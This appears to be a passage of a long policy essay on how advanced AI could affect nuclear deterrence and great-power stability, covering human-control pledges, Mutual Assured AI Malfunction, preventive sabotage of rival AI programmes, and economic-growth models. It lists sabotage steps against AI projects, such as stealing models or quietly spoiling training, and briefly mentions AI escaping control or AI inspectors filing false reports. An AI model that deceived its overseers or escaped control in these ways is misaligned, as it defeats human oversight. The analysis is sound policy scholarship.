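In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. The word "informing" could cover warning and advice, but the promise doesn't specify how much a person must check, so an officer who approved an AI's assessment after ten seconds might count as being in control.

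Russia, China, India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that national positions remain unclear and that states have no shared understanding of the main terms. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers had no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations and were not discussing how to implement or enforce human control. They could start in the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to in November.

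Verification would be difficult even with agreed definitions. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to find out how a country assesses an attack, they would need access to some of its most secret software, and engineers could change that software after the inspectors left.

Israel and North Korea have not made the promise that the other seven nuclear states have. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep it, because automated launch might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, and the Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent.

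## Preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

A government that fears a rival's AI will take away its ability to retaliate might also sabotage the rival's AI programme or bomb its data centres while its own nuclear weapons still protect it. It would be acting on a forecast, and could start a war just as easily if the forecast was wrong. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in Kreps and colleagues that the pace of progress towards AGI matters less to stability than what leaders believe about it. A country under suspicion would struggle to correct a rival's mistaken belief, because it can't prove that its AI will never learn to find submarines.

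### Why a promise may not be enough

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which means that a settlement can fail because one side will soon be strong enough to break it and nobody can hold that side to its word.

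In a simple version, states A and B divide something worth 1 a year. A would win a war this year with probability *p*₁, and in any later year with the higher probability *p*₂. The winner takes everything from then on. A war costs B an amount *c*, and B values each year's gains at a fraction *δ* of the year before. If B attacks now, it can expect (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*. If it waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole 1, and from next year A has to offer only what B could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *δ*[(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*]. Attacking is worth more than waiting whenever

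*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

The left side measures how far power will shift. The right side is usually small, because a state that waits will later suffer the losses of a war anyway, or make equally large concessions to avoid one. A large, rapid shift can therefore lead to war even if both states know each other's strength exactly, because B has no reason to believe A's promise to go on sharing. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preemptive attacks, which a state launches because it expects its enemy to strike first.

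The inequality holds only if fighting next year would still leave B with something after its costs, which a nuclear war probably would not. In a simpler example that leaves out the timing, a state expects its share of a disputed stake to fall from 50% to 10% if it waits. Fighting now would win it 50% on average, minus the cost of the war. If the war costs 20% of the stake, the state ends up with 30%, which is better than 10%. Fighting is better than waiting only if the war costs less than 40% of the stake, the size of the expected fall. Nuclear retaliation could cost many times the whole stake, so risking it would make sense only to leaders who thought that waiting would be just as ruinous.

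Leaders will rarely be certain that the fall is coming. Suppose they see a probability *q* that a rival's AI will cut their share to 10%, and otherwise expect to keep 50%. They would then lose an average of 40*q* percentage points by waiting, so a war that would lose them 20 points is worth fighting only if *q* is above 50%. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Delaney thinks a country that developed it alone would be more than 50% likely to gain an advantage so decisive that no other country could restrain it. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10%. In the example, only Delaney's figure would justify the war. Both figures are personal estimates, and neither would justify a nuclear exchange.

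Leaders need much less conviction to launch an attack when they stand to lose less by it. Sabotage that loses the attacker 2 points and works half the time is worth trying if *q* is above 10%. But if it also carries a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would lose the attacker ten times the stake, the expected loss rises by 10 points and *q* has to be above 60%. Whether leaders attempt sabotage may therefore depend mostly on how confident they are that it won't escalate.

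### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals would have reason to act because a state that kept control of a superintelligence could dominate them, and one that lost control could endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this deterrent works without a treaty, as long as governments recognise the situation they are in.

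They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages and hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
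| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower steps to be enough in most cases. The results of training an AI are hard to predict, so engineers might blame a sabotaged model's poor performance on bad luck. A government could try to protect its project by burying the data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long as usual, and the cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the project, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

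Secret sabotage can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. Saboteurs also can't count on staying hidden. If each act independently has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that ten acts all go unnoticed is only 11%.

To keep MAIM stable, governments should spell out the steps of the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. They should build large data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which threats might not deter. They also need ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre running ordinary consumer services, which would probably require inspections. They should agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet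 Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for such arrangements and don't want it to last for decades.

They also cite leaders and thinkers who considered preventive attacks. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Chinese example also counts against their argument. China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, yet the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A rival that already had nuclear weapons would be a far more dangerous target.

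### The objections from RAND

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr restates the case against MAIM that he and two RAND colleagues made in an earlier essay. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and point out that large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. This is a fair answer if the aim is to ruin one training run, but a country with several large data centres could start again elsewhere, so sabotage would probably only delay its programme.

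It is also unclear when a state should attack. The best threshold may be the point at which AI does AI research without human involvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as a path to strategic monopoly. But companies are automating their research gradually, and outsiders would struggle to tell when people no longer played an important part in it. Hendrycks and colleagues list the definition of thresholds among the open-ended problems that no purely technical solution can settle. They argue, however, that deterrence doesn't need an agreed threshold, because a state can expect an attack as soon as any rival finds the risk unacceptable. That prospect might make a cautious government more careful, but without an agreed threshold a nervous rival could attack a harmless project.

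An attacker would need very good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival's project is dangerous, and that intelligence agencies recognise 80% of dangerous projects but wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. Only about 30% of their warnings would then be right.

Inspections could improve on this, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that AI is almost impossible to inspect safely. Civilian and military AI look alike, so inspectors would need to see algorithms and data that reveal military and commercial secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, an idea they call speculative. Such a system could examine a data centre's code and report only whether it broke the rules, but both governments would have to trust the system not to leak secrets or give false reports.

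Mazarr argues that MAIM might even speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then block the attack. Since neither side could be sure when the critical moment had come, he and his colleagues foresaw "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". His most persuasive objection is to the comparison with mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would require both sides to stay ready to do so.

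Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough not to fall far behind, and above all make its AI systems and the rest of society harder to disrupt. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would achieve little, because the two countries trust each other too little.

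Protection does more, because it reduces what an attacker can expect to gain. In the earlier example, sabotage that cost 2 points and worked half the time was worth trying if *q* was above 10%. If backups and dispersed data centres cut the chance of success to 10%, sabotage would be worth trying only if *q* was above 50%.

But the same protection could shield a state about to gain a monopoly, which would alarm anyone who shared Hendrycks and colleagues' fears. The incentive to attack depends largely on how suddenly AI produces a military advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years of delay before discoveries become useful products. In that case, no single moment would be the last chance to attack, and a country that fell behind would have time to respond. He concedes that one obvious threshold could change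 this.

### Ways to discourage an attack

Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack: protecting the AI programme, threatening retaliation, and making peace more attractive to the rival. These can conflict, because a country can't both make its data centres safe from attack and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Sharing technology might calm a rival, but would also make it stronger.

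Threats of retaliation work best against large attacks, because the attacker's identity is obvious and the damage could justify a military response. After a small cyberattack, the victim may not know whom to blame or may not want to risk a war. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return might not help, because a country that was losing the race could accept damage to its own AI in order to damage its rival's more advanced AI. Mueller therefore favours better ways of tracing attacks, which make retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who hasn't attacked.

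He also questions whether China would want to attack at all. It might prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work, then copy the results and put them to better use, in which case espionage would serve it better than sabotage.

Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. Such claims are hard for a government to control, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate. Officials in Beijing can also read the essays predicting that the United States will build a superintelligence able to disarm China.

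### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. Rivals can't see how capable the software in a data centre is, and governments tend to assume the worst when they don't know. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

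Kreps therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI, provided that rivals can track each other's progress through published tests, computing use and other visible signs. She thinks AGI could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Openness would help with another of Fearon's causes of war, private information, which leads governments to misjudge each other's strength and gives each reasons to bluff. But it doesn't solve the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know exactly what is coming. A faster shift in power could make that problem worse. Over ten years, the rising state could compensate its rival a little each year, but if the same shift took a few months, the rival might have to choose between attacking and losing almost everything. Delaney adds that a country might become more frightened if it learned how advanced its rival's AI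 was.

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, objects that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that a faster race would make accidents and crises more likely. He also expects a much shorter timetable than Kreps, who assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

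Delaney would rather find ways to make promises believable. Reliable lie detection might show whether leaders meant to keep an agreement, and developers might build an AI that refused to help its own country dominate others. A rival would need some way to check both, but the benefit could be large. In the earlier example, a believable guarantee of more than 30% of the stake would remove the reason for a war that caused losses worth 20% of it.

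### What losing the race would mean

The case for a preventive attack also depends on what the loser of an AI race would lose. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than which country develops AGI first. If deterrence holds, the loser can still defend its own territory. The winner could fight more freely elsewhere, because nuclear powers generally don't threaten nuclear war over conflicts that don't endanger their survival. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, for example. If another country won the race, the United States would therefore lose much of its military influence abroad but could still deter an invasion.

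If AGI does not threaten nuclear deterrence, a country that attacked a nuclear-armed rival to stay ahead in AI would risk its own destruction to avoid losing influence. But if AGI does threaten deterrence, Goldstein and Salib expect governments to take extreme measures to preserve it. A country might set its missiles to launch automatically unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals. A weaker state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile where it was stored and cause a nuclear winter, a severe global cooling that no missile defence could prevent. That threat would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would also destroy the state that made it.

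Goldstein and Salib are unsure which of these futures is more likely. Governments will be unsure too, so they might take such measures, or attack a rival's data centres, even if AI would never have threatened their weapons.

### How likely an attack is

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Sabotage might not stop a rival's programme. A war with a nuclear power would also be hard to justify when the rival's activity looked harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think governments might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. An attack would be most likely if the rival's AI were obviously improving itself rapidly.

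Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. A state could also slow a rival's AI by destroying or seizing Taiwan's chip factories, and might think this less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than an attack on the rival's own territory.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to build superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. Mazarr likewise reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This evidence comes largely from public behaviour, so it can't rule out a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues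 also worry that American talk of a race could push China into one. They fault Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first.

Mueller recommends talks between the two countries on reducing AI risks. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. An incident channel could help if one country's AI agent accidentally broke into the other's systems, or if one side suspected sabotage after a training run failed. It would be less useful for proving innocence, since a real saboteur would also deny responsibility.

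An agreement reached in talks can't bind a country that later becomes strong enough to ignore it, but talks could still produce cooperation that doesn't depend on promises about the future. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under human control, because no government benefits if its rival's AI escapes. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

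## North Korea and the limits of economic superiority

A country that won the AI race might become so much richer than its rivals that it could dominate them even with their nuclear weapons intact. Aschenbrenner predicts in Situational Awareness that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", that wealth can't buy that kind of dominance over a state that can still retaliate.

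### The power to hurt

Fearon begins with a point from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling thought thermonuclear bombs were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army, not because they are enormously destructive.

Fearon's next premise is that a state that carefully protects its nuclear weapons will be able to retaliate even against an enemy with advanced AI.

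If that is right, economic size matters much less for defence than it used to. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on how its soldiers, tanks and aircraft compared with the enemy's, and therefore on its population and industry. A country that can destroy several of an invader's cities doesn't need to match the invader's army.

Fearon compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match, which the bigger or more skilful side usually wins. A serious dispute between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

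In a simple model of deterrence, a state accepts a chance of nuclear war of up to *v*/*c*, where *v* is the value of what is in dispute and *c* is what the state would lose in a nuclear war. If Kim Jong Un thinks losing power would be as bad as a nuclear war, his limit is 100%. If removing him is worth 2% of what the United States would lose in a nuclear war, the American limit is 2%. Making the United States much richer would not raise either limit, and it could lower the American one, because a richer country has more to lose.

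Fearon means this to apply to superintelligence as well as human-level AI, so he has to limit what AI could do. Otherwise anyone could answer every objection by imagining a cleverer machine. He suggests that AI can't break the laws of physics or predict the result of a general's private coin toss between plans. He also suggests that it would struggle to make large organisations cooperate. Building even a brilliantly designed drone swarm takes factories and thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. This last limit is the weakest, since automated factories would need fewer people to agree. Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems.

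### North Korea

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output. This figure is rough because North Korea publishes no reliable statistics, but the gap is certainly enormous. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons still make the Kim government quite secure against invasion, and that having thousands more warheads has given the United States no noticeable ability to stop North Korea's weapons programme.

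North Korea is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it looks, because nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. China has had a defence treaty with it since 1961, and Fearon himself notes that Seoul is close enough to the border for North Korea to devastate the city with conventional missiles. The United States also failed to stop the weapons programme before it produced a bomb, and fear of nuclear retaliation can't have been the reason.

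Other countries' experience gives Fearon better support. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and went to war with Iran in 2026, and neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew its government. Three cases can't prove the rule, but no country has tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state on the scale of the Iraq invasion.

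### Russia

Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's. That is roughly right at market exchange rates, but Russia pays its soldiers and arms workers in roubles, so local prices matter too. After adjusting for them, the American economy is only about four times as large. On either measure, Winter-Levy says, American leverage has real limits, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear escalation over anything it cares about enough.

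The war in Ukraine shows some limits of economic superiority. Western governments armed Ukraine and froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves, but they did not send troops to fight. Joe Biden said in 2022 that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Russia's nuclear weapons therefore seem to have deterred NATO from joining the war, but not from freezing Russia's reserves.

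Russia's nuclear weapons did not fully protect its own territory either. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk region and held some of it for months. Russia fought back with conventional forces. This fits the auction, since Russia did not consider a strip of borderland worth a nuclear war, but it means that nuclear weapons don't make every border safe.

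### How large the gap could become

In 2024 the American economy produced about $29 trillion at market exchange rates and China's a little under $19 trillion, a ratio of just over 1.5. If AI raised American growth to 30% a year for ten years while China grew at 4%, the ratio would rise by a factor of 1.3/1.04, or 1.25, each year and reach about 14 to 1.

That is close to America's present lead over Russia and far below its lead over North Korea. Reaching 1,000 to 1 would take another 19 years at the same rates. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy is already larger than America's, so the ratio would start at about 0.75 and reach only 7.

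But 30% may be too low. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast production could grow if AI and robots replaced human workers. Today, an economy that kept building factories would run out of people to staff them. An automated economy could manufacture its own workers, and Binder estimates that its physical output could double about once a year with no new technology. If people consumed half of the output, output would double every 20 months.

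The table applies these rates for ten years to a starting ratio of 1.5.

| American growth | Chinese growth | Ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 4% a year | 14 to 1 |
| Doubles every 20 months | 4% a year | 65 to 1 |
| Doubles every year | 4% a year | about 1,040 to 1 |
| Doubles every year | 4% for two years, then doubles every year | 5.5 to 1 |

At Binder's fastest rate, the United States would have a North Korea-sized lead over China within ten years, but only if China failed to automate for the whole decade. If China followed two years later, the lead would stop growing at 5.5 to 1. If it followed after seven months, which is Pimpale's estimate of the present gap in AI, the lead would stop at about 2.2 to 1. The length of a rival's delay therefore matters far more than the exact growth rate.

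Growth would also start more slowly than the table assumes. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two more to double again. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a stage before robots take over, in which AI directs human workers and physical output rises tenfold within a few years. Robot production doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. A shortage of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is still 30 times current output.

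The United States also might not be the country that pulls ahead. China already manufactures considerably more than America, so a US-to-China ratio based on factory output would start below 1. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

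### What the money could buy

The natural conclusion from Fearon's argument is that a 14-fold economic lead shouldn't let the United States dictate to China, since a 1,000-fold lead doesn't let it dictate to North Korea. But this comparison considers only the size of the lead, not what a government could do with its wealth. The United States has never spent more than a small part of its income on trying to disarm North Korea.

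Ten years of 30% growth would raise annual American output from $29 trillion to about $400 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office's design for a national missile defence would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $60 billion a year. A system 100 times as large would cost $6 trillion a year, which is about a fifth of American output today but 1.5% of $400 trillion. If its orbital layer grew in proportion, it could engage 1,000 missiles at once instead of ten. By comparison, China has 547 launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea. The $950 billion network of 9.5 million short-range ocean sensors would cost about a quarter of 1% of a year's output at the $400 trillion level.

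This is the most serious problem for Fearon's argument, because it requires only current designs in unprecedented quantities, without any technological breakthrough. But China would see the build-up and have most of a decade to prepare countermeasures. Fearon mentions a suggestion that a country worried about its missile submarines being detected at sea could put them in a large lake, such as Lake Qinghai in China, where no foreign navy could follow them.

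Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, but most of those weapons could not stop a nuclear missile.

### Outgrowing the world peacefully

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could grow to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. Two countries growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI lets an economy turn output into more labour, and labour into more output, larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones.

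Forethought models a country's output after *t* years as *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* sets the pace of growth. Suppose one country starts with 1.5 times the output of another, and they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. The larger country's output would be 2.25 times the smaller's after 10 years, 6 times after 15 years and 51 times after 16.5 years. Two months later the formula gives infinite output, so it must stop applying before then. But it shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming after years of looking stable.

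Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or alliance would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. That is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total.

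The objection that Forethought finds most persuasive is that other countries would copy the technology. American AI companies would earn most by selling their services to places that already have factories, so a superintelligent AI might show German workers how to build robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay was also posted, replies that spying and copying happen at human speed, so they couldn't keep up with a country making progress at 100 times the normal rate.

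*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when a lead would shrink and when it would reinforce itself. Its model tracks two economies and the gaps between them in AI technology, the use of AI and the hardware to run it. The leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39% to 62% of the simulations, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment.

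Sytsma drew each setting at random from a wide range, so those percentages are not forecasts. The range for one setting meant that a technology lead reinforced itself in about five-eighths of the simulations, and those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI that improves AI would keep the leader ahead, which nobody yet knows.

The simulations are more useful on timing. In Sytsma's model, once the leader was five times as rich as the follower, the follower could respond by restricting the leader's access to computing hardware and supplies. A medium-strength version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of the cases with it. A government that expected a race with self-reinforcing technology would have a strong reason to act early, perhaps by force.

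Sytsma says that such an economic lead doesn't imply the power to coerce. Forethought also sets military responses aside, which matters most for its boldest suggestion, that a leading country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the resources of the solar system. Those resources include more than a billion times the solar energy that reaches the earth. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming might accept a serious risk of war to prevent it, even if nobody had attacked its territory.

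### What deterrence leaves exposed

Nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high, so a rich country could still take a great deal from a nuclear-armed rival. It could win over the rival's allies with investment, shut the rival's companies out of foreign markets and hire the rival's best scientists. A rival that would risk nuclear war to save all its foreign trade probably wouldn't do so to save a twentieth of it, and the richer country could take one twentieth at a time.

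A richer country can't automatically make others obey it. Winter-Levy says that sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states. Nuclear weapons aren't the only obstacle, since the United States had an overwhelming technological advantage over the Taliban and still lost.

AI could also help a country win limited conventional wars. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. China might similarly use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon expects that if several states had the same AI, it would favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under fire.

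He expects the greatest dangers to come from individuals and small groups, which AI could help to make biological weapons or to spread propaganda that leaves a society too divided to govern itself. Nuclear retaliation is of little use against a terrorist group with no territory.

### A great power with more to lose

North Korea may be a misleading model for China or Russia. Kim could expect to lose his life if he lost power, and he has little foreign trade left for an enemy to cut off. Most disputes between great powers don't threaten a government's survival. China also has a richer society to protect, which might make it less willing to risk nuclear war. But it can do far more damage to the United States than North Korea can.

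The *v*/*c* rule shows why the kind of dispute matters. The limits below are invented, and the last column assumes that AI-funded defences cut American losses in a nuclear war by three-quarters.

| What is in dispute | Rival's limit | American limit now | American limit with the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's hold on power | 100% | 2% | 8% |
| Taiwan | 20% | 10% | 40% |

The defences make no difference to the dispute with North Korea, because Kim would still outbid the United States by a wide margin. They do reverse the result over Taiwan, where China would now back down first even though it could still destroy American cities.

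Fearon's argument is therefore strongest on invasion and the survival of governments, where he uses it most. Economic superiority could matter much more in disputes where neither side's survival is in question, if the richer country spent its money on reducing the harm its rival could do. China could restore its position by building enough extra missiles to offset the defences, but it would have to pay for them from an economy a fourteenth the size of its rival's.

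## Economic disruption and the Russian nuclear force in the 1990s

AI can change an economy without anyone defeating an opponent. A company that replaces its call centre with software doesn't have to find hidden submarines or beat an enemy that is trying to stop it. The economic-disruption argument rests on this difference. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- Military routes around nuclear deterrence are slow to build, and rivals can counter them.
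- Economic effects don't require victory over an opponent, and they have already begun.
- AI's main effect will therefore be upheaval in work, output and public finance, not the end of nuclear deterrence.

### Who holds which part

The argument draws on several writers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations are slow to change how they work. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, concluded in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gained most from earlier industrial revolutions did so more by spreading new technologies widely through their economies than by leading in invention. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much larger effects from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Most AI value will come from broad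 automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that most of the value will come from AI doing ordinary jobs, whereas Aschenbrenner emphasises automated scientists.

None of these works is mainly about nuclear deterrence. They support the claim that AI will matter a great deal to the economy, but not the claim that its military effects will be smaller.

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon defends the premise about military routes but doesn't reach the economic conclusion. He reviews five security problems listed by two RAND researchers. He thinks two of the problems, sudden "wonder weapons" and a shift in the global balance of power, are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He worries more about divisive propaganda and about small groups getting weapons of mass destruction. He writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, more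 than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. States are more restrained because they fear retaliation and don't want to infect their own people.

Fearon's ranking shows a gap in the argument. Even if every military way around deterrence fails, economic upheaval doesn't necessarily come next, because AI could do other kinds of harm.

### What the economy shows so far

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that AI's economic effects have begun, but most are still modest. In their August 2026 update on AI and employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

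Companies are adopting AI steadily. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI, based on a Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years, though not necessarily to replace workers. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

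AI increases output less than it increases activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. This is probably because someone still has to test the software, decide what to release and find people who want it.

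Similar bottlenecks would slow a weapons programme. The economic-disruption argument therefore works only if AI is good enough to upset the economy but not good enough to produce decisive weapons quickly. AI might stay in that range for years, because software can spread through offices without new factories. But Pimpale's argument for cheap interceptors also requires only AI that does most engineering and office work. If he is right, the same AI that causes mass unemployment among engineers would also make missile defence affordable.

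### The likeliest effect and the largest expected harm

"Main effect" can mean the most likely effect or the one with the largest expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a war that killed 500 million people would mean five million expected deaths. Someone who is 99% sure that AI won't cause a nuclear war could therefore still consider nuclear war the most important danger from AI.

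The expected number of deaths depends on two uncertain numbers, the death toll of a war and the chance that it happens. *How many people would be killed as a direct result*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives about 88 million direct deaths in a war between the United States and Russia, under its more pessimistic assumptions. A total of 500 million would have to include many deaths from other causes, such as hunger. If we count only the 88 million, a 1% chance of war means 880,000 expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance means 88,000.

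Uncertainty about AI's effect on the risk of war raises the expected harm. Suppose the chance of war is 1% now, and AI is equally likely to multiply it by ten or divide it by ten. The average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, so expected deaths rise about fivefold even though AI is as likely to lower the risk as to raise it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out this asymmetry.

Economic collapse can also kill on a large scale, so economic disruption is not necessarily a mild alternative to war. *Russian mortality trends for 1991-2001* (Men, Brennan and colleagues, 2003) estimates that 2.5 to 3 million more Russian adults died in middle age between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at 1991 death rates. Alcohol and a failing health system contributed to these deaths along with the economy. Even so, the total is at least half of the five million expected deaths in the example, in a single country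 of about 150 million people.

### What happened to Russia's nuclear forces

Economic disruption could also make nuclear war more likely. Russia after the Soviet collapse is the best test of this, since no other country with a large nuclear arsenal has gone through comparable disruption. Russian output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998, according to official figures. The government struggled to collect taxes and often paid its soldiers months late.

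Russia could no longer afford to keep many submarines at sea. In a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article, Lieber and Press put Russian missile submarine patrols at about 60 in 1990 and about two a year after 2000. If two patrols lasted 70 days each and didn't overlap, Russia would have had no missile submarine at sea for 225 days a year.

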